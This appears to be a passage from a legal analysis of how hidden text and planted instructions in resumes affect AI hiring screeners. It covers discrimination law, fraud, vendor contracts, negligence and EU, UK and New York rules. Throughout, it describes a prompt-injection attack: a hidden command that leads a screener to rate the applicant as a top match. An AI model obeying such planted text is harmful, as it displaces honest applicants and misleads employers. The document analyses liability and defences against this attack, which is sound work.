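An employer may argue that a rejected applicant could have avoided the disadvantage. This argument is fairly strong when the employer rejected her for text she hid deliberately, because she could have left it out. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in Garcia v. Spun Steak (1993), when it held that an English-only rule had no disparate impact on bilingual employees who could readily comply. The argument does not work against an applicant who didn't know the text was in her file and so couldn't choose to leave it out.

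The employer's argument that applicants' conduct caused the disadvantage is much weaker against an honest applicant who lost an interview to someone who used hidden instructions. She hid nothing, and her rivals' conduct harmed her only because the employer's software rewarded it. In Griggs, part of the disadvantage also began outside the company, in segregated schools that had given Black residents an inferior education, but the company's requirements turned it into lost jobs.

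The employer's best response comes from Wards Cove, which requires a plaintiff to show that a specific practice created the gap. The Office of Legal Counsel reads this strictly and excludes gaps that result from "external factors". An employer could describe cheating by applicants as an external factor, since the gap would disappear if everyone were honest. But the gap would also disappear if the software ignored hidden text, and the employer controls the software, so the honest applicant seems to have the better argument. No court appears to have decided the question.

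The plaintiff would still need evidence that hidden text, rather than a difference in qualifications, produced the gap between the groups. An employer that scored each resume with and without the hidden text would have this evidence. Without it, the plaintiff might have to challenge the screener as a whole, using the groups' overall selection rates.

### Can an employer defend a screener that is easy to manipulate?

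Much depends on how the court defines the practice. If the practice is ranking resumes by how well they match a job, the employer has a plausible defence. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of supporting evidence, known as validation:

- Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict important parts of job performance.
- Content evidence shows that the procedure tests a representative part of the work.
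- Construct evidence shows that it measures a characteristic important to the job.

The employer's defence is much weaker if the practice is giving credit for text that recruiters cannot see. A hidden command is not evidence of any ability. A hidden list of true skills is relevant to the job, but the software can't distinguish it from an invented list.

A good average result would not show that the practice is lawful. In the extreme example, the screener may have chosen well for 400 of the 500 interviews. The entire gap between the groups comes from the other 100, which it awarded for a reason unrelated to the job. A validation study that used only resumes without hidden instructions would not detect this problem.

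The Office of Legal Counsel argues that selection procedures are presumptively job-related and that an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. This would make the employer's task much easier, since almost any resume screener would meet that standard, including one that is easy to fool.

The plaintiff's proposed alternative is therefore likely to be the strongest part of her case. If the employer removed hidden text before scoring, the gap in the example would disappear and the ranking would become more accurate. The detection software would also cost very little. The employer could object that the software might delete legitimate text, but the employer could test how often that happened.

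The parties might also disagree about how good the alternative has to be. According to the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, it must meet the employer's needs without causing the same unjustified harm. The Office of Legal Counsel requires it to be "equally effective", taking cost into account, and would reject one whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The Office adds "equally effective" in square brackets when it quotes the statute, which does not contain those words, and takes them from Wards Cove and the plurality opinion in Watson. Under the 1991 Act, however, courts must apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before Wards Cove was decided, so Watson gives the Office better support. Removing hidden text could meet even the Office's stricter standard.

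An employer that discovers a gap can't correct it by setting a lower passing score for the disadvantaged group, because the 1991 Act prohibits different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. Hu and colleagues assumed the same restriction in their model of manipulation. Discarding a ranking because of its racial results is risky because in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. Removing hidden text from every resume carries less risk, since the employer has a reason to do it whichever group benefits.

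### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and the EEOC to review its pending investigations.

On September 15, 2025, the EEOC instructed its offices to close all charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month, with limited exceptions. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff were to send the workers "right to sue" letters by October 31. A worker who receives one has 90 days to sue.

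Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, challenged the closures in Cross v. EEOC. She had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks, which she said harmed women more than men. The EEOC had been investigating since January 2024 but closed her case under the new instruction. Cross argued that the instruction violated the agency's duties under Title VII and that the EEOC had adopted it without following the required procedure.

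The court dismissed the case on November 25, 2025, without deciding whether the instruction was lawful. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2025) explain in *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* that Cross lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because federal courts do not generally order the executive branch to investigate other people. The judge noted that Cross could still sue Amazon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* listed no appeal when last updated in July 2026.

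The EEOC went further in June 2026 with a new enforcement plan. Its previous plan had relied on both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the change. She cited the growing use of AI in employment decisions and the "inherent biases" it can contain, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

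Five days after the plan, the Office of Legal Counsel issued the opinion that the EEOC's chair had requested, concluding that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will make decisions based on race to balance their numbers. It would limit disparate impact claims to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

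The concern about quotas has support in Supreme Court opinions, including Wards Cove. But the Court decided Griggs on the understanding that the company had not intended to discriminate, and the test that Congress adopted in 1991 does not mention intent. The Office justifies its narrower reading partly by relying on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 ruling on voting rights. Courts have not settled whether that reasoning applies to employment.

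*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the opinion does not have the force of law. Employers can still use its arguments in court.

The Uniform Guidelines still appear to be in force for private employers as of December 2026, but the EEOC plans to repeal them. According to Constangy's *The Big Ten*, the agency's summer regulatory agenda includes a final rule to rescind them and a proposal to end the related record-keeping requirements. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review.

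The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring regulations, but it kept the requirement that selection methods be related to the job. The change took effect on July 31 and makes little practical difference to private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

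Repealing the guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from federal regulations but would not change Title VII. Courts could still consider selection ratios and significance tests as evidence of disparate impact.

### Private lawsuits

Applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they do not need the agency to investigate it or agree with them. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick describes the Justice Department's opinion as a major shift in the government's position that leaves the statute unchanged. Some state laws also allow disparate impact claims. The best-known private suit over AI screening, Mobley v. Workday, includes age discrimination claims under a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left aside.

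A private plaintiff who wins a disparate impact claim under Title VII can receive back pay and a court order to change the practice, but not the compensatory or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. Few applicants could justify paying for statistical experts over one lost interview, so cases are more likely to proceed as group lawsuits.

Evidence may also become harder to obtain. A plaintiff needs selection rates by race or sex, and the Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep information about the impact of their selection procedures. In June 2026 the White House extended its approval of these record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026), but the EEOC now plans to end them. An applicant who lost an interview to someone who hid text in an application would also have difficulty proving it, because only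 the employer or its vendor has the relevant files.

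## Who is liable when a planted instruction changes the outcome?

No court appears to have ruled on hidden text in a resume as of December 2026. In the closest case, reported by Mintz, a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to the court's AI system in a petition. That case is only a loose guide to hiring, because a court can punish lawyers who appear before it, while an employer can only reject or sue an applicant. Liability in a hiring case has to be inferred from general fraud, employment and negligence law, and a court could disagree with any of the inferences.

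In the United States, the employer would probably bear most of the loss. It can easily dismiss an applicant who hid text but will seldom recover much money from her. Its contract with the vendor may also limit what the vendor owes. A better-qualified applicant who lost an interview probably has no claim unless she can show discrimination.

### Losing the offer or the job

Most American employment is at will, so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not prohibit. An employer that finds hidden text can usually withdraw an offer or dismiss an employee without proving that the person lied, whether the text contained invented skills, true skills or only an instruction. Many union members and civil servants can demand a good reason for dismissal. An invented qualification would normally be a good reason, but a hidden list of true skills might not be, especially if the employee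 has done the job well for years.

Employers have to hold applicants of different races and sexes to the same standard. In McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation (1976), a company dismissed two white employees accused of stealing cargo but kept a Black employee accused of the same theft. The Supreme Court held that the dismissed employees could sue for race discrimination even if they were guilty. An employer risks a similar claim if it treats hidden text as initiative in one applicant and as dishonesty in another of a different race or sex.

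Hidden text can also reduce what an employee recovers if the employer has discriminated against her. In McKennon v. Nashville Banner (1995), a newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old secretary, who sued for age discrimination. The newspaper then learned that she had copied confidential documents while she worked there. The Supreme Court held that this after-acquired evidence did not defeat her claim, because the newspaper could not have dismissed her for something it did not know about. But it also held that if an employer proves it would have dismissed the employee for the misconduct alone, she generally cannot get her job back, and back pay generally stops on the day the employer discovered the misconduct.

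Suppose an employer dismisses a worker in March because of her age and finds hidden text in her old resume in September, while preparing for trial. She would normally receive back pay for the roughly six months in between. To limit her pay to that period, the employer would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the text, which would be difficult if it had kept other employees who did the same. A federal appeals court applied this rule to a false job application in Wallace v. Dunn Construction (1995), so it probably extends to resumes.

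### Could the applicant be liable for fraud?

To recover money, the employer would normally have to prove that the applicant knowingly made a false statement of fact to influence its decision, and that it justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

False hidden qualifications fit this test best. The applicant could argue that nobody at the company read them, but a court would probably find that the employer relied on them through its software. Most states already recognise contracts made by software without human review. She would have a better defence if a recruiter later interviewed her and could easily have checked the qualification. The employer's loss may also be small if she did the work she was paid for.

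If the hidden text lists real qualifications, the employer has almost no fraud claim, because the applicant stated nothing false. A bare instruction to rate the applicant highly is harder to classify, because it is neither true nor false, and courts usually treat general praise as opinion. The employer could argue that the applicant concealed an important fact, that she had tampered with the rating. This argument is untested but plausible, because courts sometimes treat active concealment like a false statement.

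Many application forms already ask applicants to certify that their information is accurate. Employers could strengthen their position by also asking them to confirm that the file contains no text intended only for software. An applicant who knowingly gave a false answer would have made a clear misrepresentation, whatever the hidden text contained, but one whose template had added the text without her knowledge would have made an innocent mistake.

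Criminal fraud law could apply to the worst cases. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who uses an important lie to obtain money through a transaction can commit federal wire fraud without intending the victim to lose money. A salary obtained through invented qualifications might qualify. English law is clearer about software, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to a machine. In England, Jon Andrewes went to prison after inventing qualifications to become chief executive of a hospice, and in 2022 the UK Supreme Court restored an order to confiscate about £97,000 from him. His lies were visible and went on for years, so his case offers little guidance on how a court would treat a single hidden sentence.

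Computer misuse law fits planted instructions less well. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without permission or entering parts of it that are off limits. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this rule by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was allowed to use it. An applicant who uploads a resume through the employer's website is also using a system that is open to her.

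Another part of the act prohibits intentionally causing unauthorised damage, which includes impairing the integrity of data, by sending "information, code, or command". A prosecutor could argue that a hidden instruction is a command and that a false rating is corrupted data. But the software worked as built when it produced the bad assessment, and an ordinary lie on an online form can lead to the same result. A court would probably hesitate to treat such lies as computer crimes, and no prosecution over hidden text in a resume has surfaced.

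### Why the employer cannot blame the software

An employer that uses a screener to reject applicants is still making the selection decisions, so it remains responsible if they are discriminatory. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after it gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal held the airline liable for everything on its website. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a Connecticut law signed in May bars employers from using their reliance on automated decision technology as a defence to state discrimination claims.

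Blaming the applicant is a stronger defense against her own claims than against anyone else's. A customer injured by an unqualified employee can hold the employer liable in two ways. The first is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose them. A customer harmed by a technician's careless repair therefore doesn't need to know how the technician got the job.

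The second is negligent hiring. The injured person must show that the employee was unfit for the job, that the employer knew or should have known this, and that the unfitness caused the harm. This claim is most useful when the employee acted outside his duties. In Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments (1983), an apartment manager with a record of violent crime used his passkey to enter a tenant's home and rape her. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against his employers, who had done little to check his past before giving him access to every apartment.

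In most negligent hiring cases, the hidden instruction would matter less than what the employer did next. The instruction explains why the recruiter considered the applicant, but not why the recruiter failed to check a licence. If the employer skipped a routine check that would have exposed the problem, it was careless with or without the hidden text. If no reasonable check would have exposed the problem, the injured person will probably lose unless they can show that the employer was unreasonable to rely on an unprotected screener for that kind of job. That argument would be stronger against a hospital hiring nurses than against a shop hiring cashiers.

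### Does the displaced applicant have a claim?

A private employer has no general duty to hire the best candidate, or even to read every resume. An applicant who loses an interview to someone less qualified therefore usually has no claim against the employer unless the loss resulted from discrimination. Some public employers must follow merit-based hiring rules, which may give a rejected applicant a right to complain or appeal.

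She could try to sue the manipulator for interfering with a prospective economic relationship. In many states she would have to show that she would probably have got the job and that the manipulator used wrongful means. The California Supreme Court rejected a comparable claim in Roy Allan Slurry Seal v. American Asphalt South (2017). Two companies had lost public road contracts to a competitor that they alleged illegally underpaid its workers. They had submitted the second-lowest bids, but the court held that they had no existing relationship with the public agencies, only a hope of one. An applicant waiting to hear about an interview is in an even weaker position, because employers have more freedom in choosing whom to hire than public agencies have in awarding contracts to the lowest bidder.

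Courts sometimes compensate people for losing a chance. In Chaplin v Hicks (1911), an English theatre manager ran a contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 acting jobs. He failed to give one finalist a proper opportunity to attend the selection, and the court upheld her award of £100, even though nobody could know whether she would have won. But the manager had broken a contract with her, and employers rarely make applicants a similar promise. An employer that promised to have a person review every application, or to assess everyone only on stated criteria, might give a displaced applicant a better argument.

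### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on vendors' liability concerns discrimination, not hidden text. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening tools from Workday, a large HR software company, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers, so he had to show that laws written mainly for employers also covered their software supplier.

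His first theory, that Workday was an employment agency, failed because he had not alleged enough facts to support it. In February 2024 he filed a new complaint calling Workday an indirect employer or an agent of the employers, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The EEOC filed a brief supporting him that April.

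On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the agent theory. She reasoned that an agent can be liable as an employer if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting candidates and choosing whom to advance. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. She had to accept his factual allegations at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that the tools discriminated.

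Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 does not make the software company its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. With hidden text, the vendor seems closer to Workday than to the spreadsheet maker, since the text works only if the vendor's model gives credit for it. The distinction is less clear for a product like Ashby's, in which employers write the prompt for each criterion.

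On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for the age claim, allowing other applicants aged 40 and over to join. Workday objected that its tools affected applicants differently at different employers. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that Lin found Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. The standard for this first step is low, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts look more closely after the parties exchange evidence. Strydom adds that the collective excludes people screened only on criteria the employer chose.

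The case produced several more rulings in 2026. On March 6, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Workday had cited opposite rulings from two federal appeals courts, HR Dive (2026) reports. Those rulings don't bind judges in California, but the disagreement makes an appeal more likely to matter.

In a May 29 ruling on what evidence Workday had to hand over, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday did not lose this protection by mentioning in a fact sheet that it tested for bias. A vendor might use the same reasoning to withhold tests of how easily applicants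 can manipulate its product, if lawyers had run them for legal advice.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Some customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Lin sent back the question of whether Workday at least possessed the data on its servers, and in July the answer was again no, according to Strydom. The data was in password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts barred it from freely opening. A displaced applicant looking for proof that hidden text had affected a ranking could face the same problem and have to seek it from each employer separately.

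On June 22, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for jobs in other states, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She relied on Raines v. U.S. Healthworks (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that a company that did medical screening for employers could be directly liable for its own discrimination. Under that rule, the plaintiffs do not first have to prove a case against each employer. Lin also allowed a disability claim alleging that the tools treat signs of medical leave as a proxy for illness. But Maatman and colleagues note that she struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

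Most recently, on November 10, Workday tried to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, and that their expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it. It also points out that applicants described the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

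That comparison shows that a rejection alone does not prove AI screening. The comparison is also weak evidence that the AI made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or get rejected anyway. A court would need to compare success rates by age with and without the features. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

Even if Mobley wins completely, an applicant displaced by hidden text could use the ruling against a vendor only if the screener's response to that text disadvantaged a protected group.

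### The Eightfold suit

In Kistler v. Eightfold AI, filed in January 2026, two Californian job applicants sued a hiring software company on a theory that requires no proof of discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that Eightfold collected information about them from social media and other sources and rated their likelihood of success from 0 to 5 without telling them. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law that also governs background checks. Such agencies and the employers that use them must follow rules on disclosure, consent and the correction of errors.

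Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses information that candidates or customers provide. It also argues that the act does not cover software that analyses that information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The judge heard its motion to dismiss on August 4. Epstein Becker Green, writing before the end of September, reported no decision, and no later ruling has surfaced. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, damages for a wilful violation range from $100 to $1,000, so a class of a million applicants could in theory claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

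A win for the plaintiffs could help applicants whom a detector wrongly flags for hidden text. If the flag were part of a consumer report, an applicant could obtain a copy and dispute it, and the vendor would need reasonable procedures to make its information about her as accurate as possible. The act would do less for an applicant who lost out to someone who used hidden text, because the false information was about that other person. The act may not cover a simple screener that compares only the applicant's own resume with the job description, since the suit relies heavily on Eightfold's alleged use of outside data.

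### How contracts divide the loss

A contract between an employer and its vendor can determine which of them ultimately pays for a discrimination claim, but it cannot take away an applicant's right to sue either one. In a warranty, the vendor makes a promise about its product, such as that it uses reasonable measures to detect hidden text. In an indemnity, one side promises to cover specified losses or claims that the other faces. A liability cap limits the total one side can owe the other, often to a year's fees.

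These terms matter more in discrimination cases because federal law does not automatically divide the cost. In Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for paying women less had no federal right to make its unions contribute, even though they had negotiated the pay agreements. An employer that wants its vendor to share a similar loss will usually need a contract that requires it. Even that may fail, because at least one federal appeals court has refused to enforce an indemnity that would have shifted all of a company's liability for disability discrimination to its architect.

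Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers to require contractual assurances about discrimination and data transparency. Those assurances would not cover an unqualified applicant who was hired after manipulating the software, since the failure might affect no protected group. An employer worried about manipulation would need a separate warranty covering it. Epstein Becker Green notes that some contracts cap the vendor's liability at subscription fees and disclaim any promise of legal compliance, so the employer would also need a cap high enough to make the warranty useful.

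A vendor may also try to shift the loss to the employer. Software contracts often make customers responsible for the data they put into the system, and under Workday's standard agreement the customer owns that data. A vendor could argue that a resume with a planted instruction was harmful customer data. The employer could reply that it bought the product to read strangers' resumes. A clause clearly assigning responsibility for hidden text would avoid the dispute.

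### Is failing to guard against hidden text negligent?

Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that results from the failure. A common test of reasonable care comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Under this test, leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

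Removing hidden text does well on this test. The cheaper detector built by Zhang and colleagues costs about $100 per million resumes to run. If omitting it led to one bad hire per million applications, and that hire cost $10,000, the expected loss would be 100 times the running cost. Installing and maintaining the software would add to the burden, as would deleting legitimate text by mistake, but a vendor can spread the engineering cost over many customers.

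A vendor could not defend itself by showing that its competitors also lacked protection. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry did not supply them. The applicant's dishonesty would not necessarily excuse the vendor either, because the precaution is meant to prevent that kind of dishonesty. Vendors have had public warnings about hidden text for several years, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable.

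Duty is the bigger obstacle, because American courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly between businesses that could have allocated the risk by contract. An employer that wasted money on a bad hire would therefore probably have to rely on its contract with the vendor. A displaced applicant has also suffered only a financial loss, but has no contract with the vendor. If the bad hire physically injures someone, this rule does not apply, but the injured person would still have to show that the vendor owed her a duty and that its failure was closely enough connected to the injury.

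### One unqualified hire

Suppose a heating company advertises for a gas technician with a required safety certificate. An applicant without the certificate applies. The visible text of his resume is truthful, but the file contains a hidden instruction, and the screener rates him a top match. The recruiter interviews him, does not ask for the certificate and hires him. Four months later he makes a faulty repair that starts a fire, causing $300,000 of damage to a customer's shop.

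The customer would sue the heating company, which would be liable for its employee's careless work even if it had screened him perfectly. The company's insurer might pay and then try to recover the money from someone else. The customer could also claim negligent hiring, and the unchecked certificate would be better evidence of that than the hidden instruction.

The company could dismiss the technician at once. Recovering $300,000 from him would be harder, since he probably does not have it and some states limit what employers can recover from employees for careless work. A fraud claim would also be uncertain, because his resume made no false statement. The claim would be much stronger if he had signed a form confirming that he held the certificate.

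The company might next try to recover its loss from the vendor. If the contract promised reasonable protection against hidden text but capped liability at a year's fees of $60,000, the company would still bear at least $240,000. Without such a promise, it might recover nothing. The vendor would also argue that the company could have prevented the fire by asking to see the certificate, and a court could well agree that the company caused most of its own loss.

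The customer could sue the vendor directly, but would struggle to connect a faulty repair to a resume rating. The rating only helped the technician get an interview, and the company then decided to hire him and send him to work on gas equipment. A qualified applicant who missed an interview would probably recover nothing from any of them. One bad hire would also not show that the screener disadvantaged a protected group.

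The case would be different if the technician had hidden a statement that he held the certificate. If the statement were false, the company would have a much stronger fraud claim against him, though a recruiter who opened the resume would have seen no certificate listed. If it were true, he would have been qualified, and the hidden text would have little to do with the fire.

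## What do current laws and regulators require of AI screening?

The main laws on AI hiring in force in December 2026 prohibit discrimination, and some also require notice, a bias audit or human review. None expressly requires a screener to resist manipulation by applicants. The European Union has adopted a duty to resist manipulated inputs, but it will not apply to hiring software until December 2027.

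| Law | Applies to screening in December 2026? | Express duty to resist manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | No, from 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes | No |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendments | Yes | No |
| New Jersey disparate impact rules | Yes | No |
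| California civil rights rules | Yes | No |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | No, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | No, from 1 January 2027 | No |

### The EU's duty to resist manipulated inputs

The AI Act places its heaviest requirements on AI uses it classes as high-risk, which are listed mainly in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the annex includes software intended to filter job applications or screen CVs. A vendor cannot avoid the classification just by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft guidelines a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision.

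According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protective measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

A hidden command fits this description well, because the employer authorised the applicant to upload a resume but not to change her own rating. Hidden skills are a harder case. If a model gives credit for an invented skill, the vendor could say that it correctly assessed false evidence. But *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the duty applies to the whole system, while technical research mostly concerns models. A product that gives credit for text the recruiter cannot see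 has a weakness even if its model works perfectly. The vendor could fix it by removing that text before the model reads the resume.

Article 15 also covers hidden text that nobody planted on purpose. Nolte and colleagues read its cybersecurity paragraph as covering deliberate interference and its robustness paragraph as covering accidental errors. Hidden text left over from a template would fall under the robustness paragraph, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies.

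The act requires only an "appropriate" level of resistance, so it is unclear how much a vendor must achieve. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a vendor that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but they were late. Vendors will have to declare their product's accuracy in the instructions, but Article 15 does not expressly require them to declare how well the product resists manipulation. An employer could therefore receive an accuracy figure that the vendor measured only on resumes without hidden instructions.

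Article 14 of the act also requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that human supervisors can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and override it. A recruiter can do this better if the product shows her both the extracted text and the original page. The act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, list human oversight and cybersecurity as separate requirements, so oversight does not replace protection against manipulation.

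These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date applies to employment systems.

Some screeners will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a product before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A screener launched in November 2027 could still be on sale to new customers in 2029 without meeting Article 15. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and the grace period could end quickly if regulators treat that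 as a significant change. The argument for treating it that way is strongest for products like Employ's, in which the model produces the overall verdict.

Until then, vendors and employers have a more modest duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. They could sensibly meet it by teaching recruiters about hidden text, but the regulation does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

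### Automated decisions in Europe and Britain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to screening. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's explanatory notes give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

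A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a recruiter is involved. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's rating of applicants if recruiters nearly always follow it. If nobody opened an applicant's resume because the software ranked it too low, the applicant would have a good argument that the software made the decision.

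Article 22 does not set a standard for resisting manipulation. The explanatory notes call for measures that correct inaccuracies and minimise errors, which could include removing hidden text, but the notes are not binding on their own. The right to human review also does little for an honest applicant displaced by a manipulator, because the reviewer would re-examine her resume rather than the manipulated one.

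Britain loosened its version of the rule in February 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on solely automated decisions with permission to make them, subject to safeguards. Employers must tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the rules would still apply if a recruiter approved every recommendation without looking at it.

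The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations in its November 2024 report. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from details such as names. The main findings concerned fairness, accuracy, transparency and excessive data collection, rather than manipulation by applicants. The office made recruitment a priority again in its June 2025 AI strategy.

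### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring. The audit compares the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity, but it does not have to test whether the tool chooses qualified people or whether applicants can fool it.

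Many LLM screeners may fall outside New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters don't use a tool in any of these ways, and so publish no audit results.

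In a 2024 study led by Lucas Wright, students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The employers that posted neither did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. The state's auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

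The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A complaint-based system will miss many of these cases, because applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain about it.

Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will become generally more aggressive under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

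### Illinois, New Jersey and California

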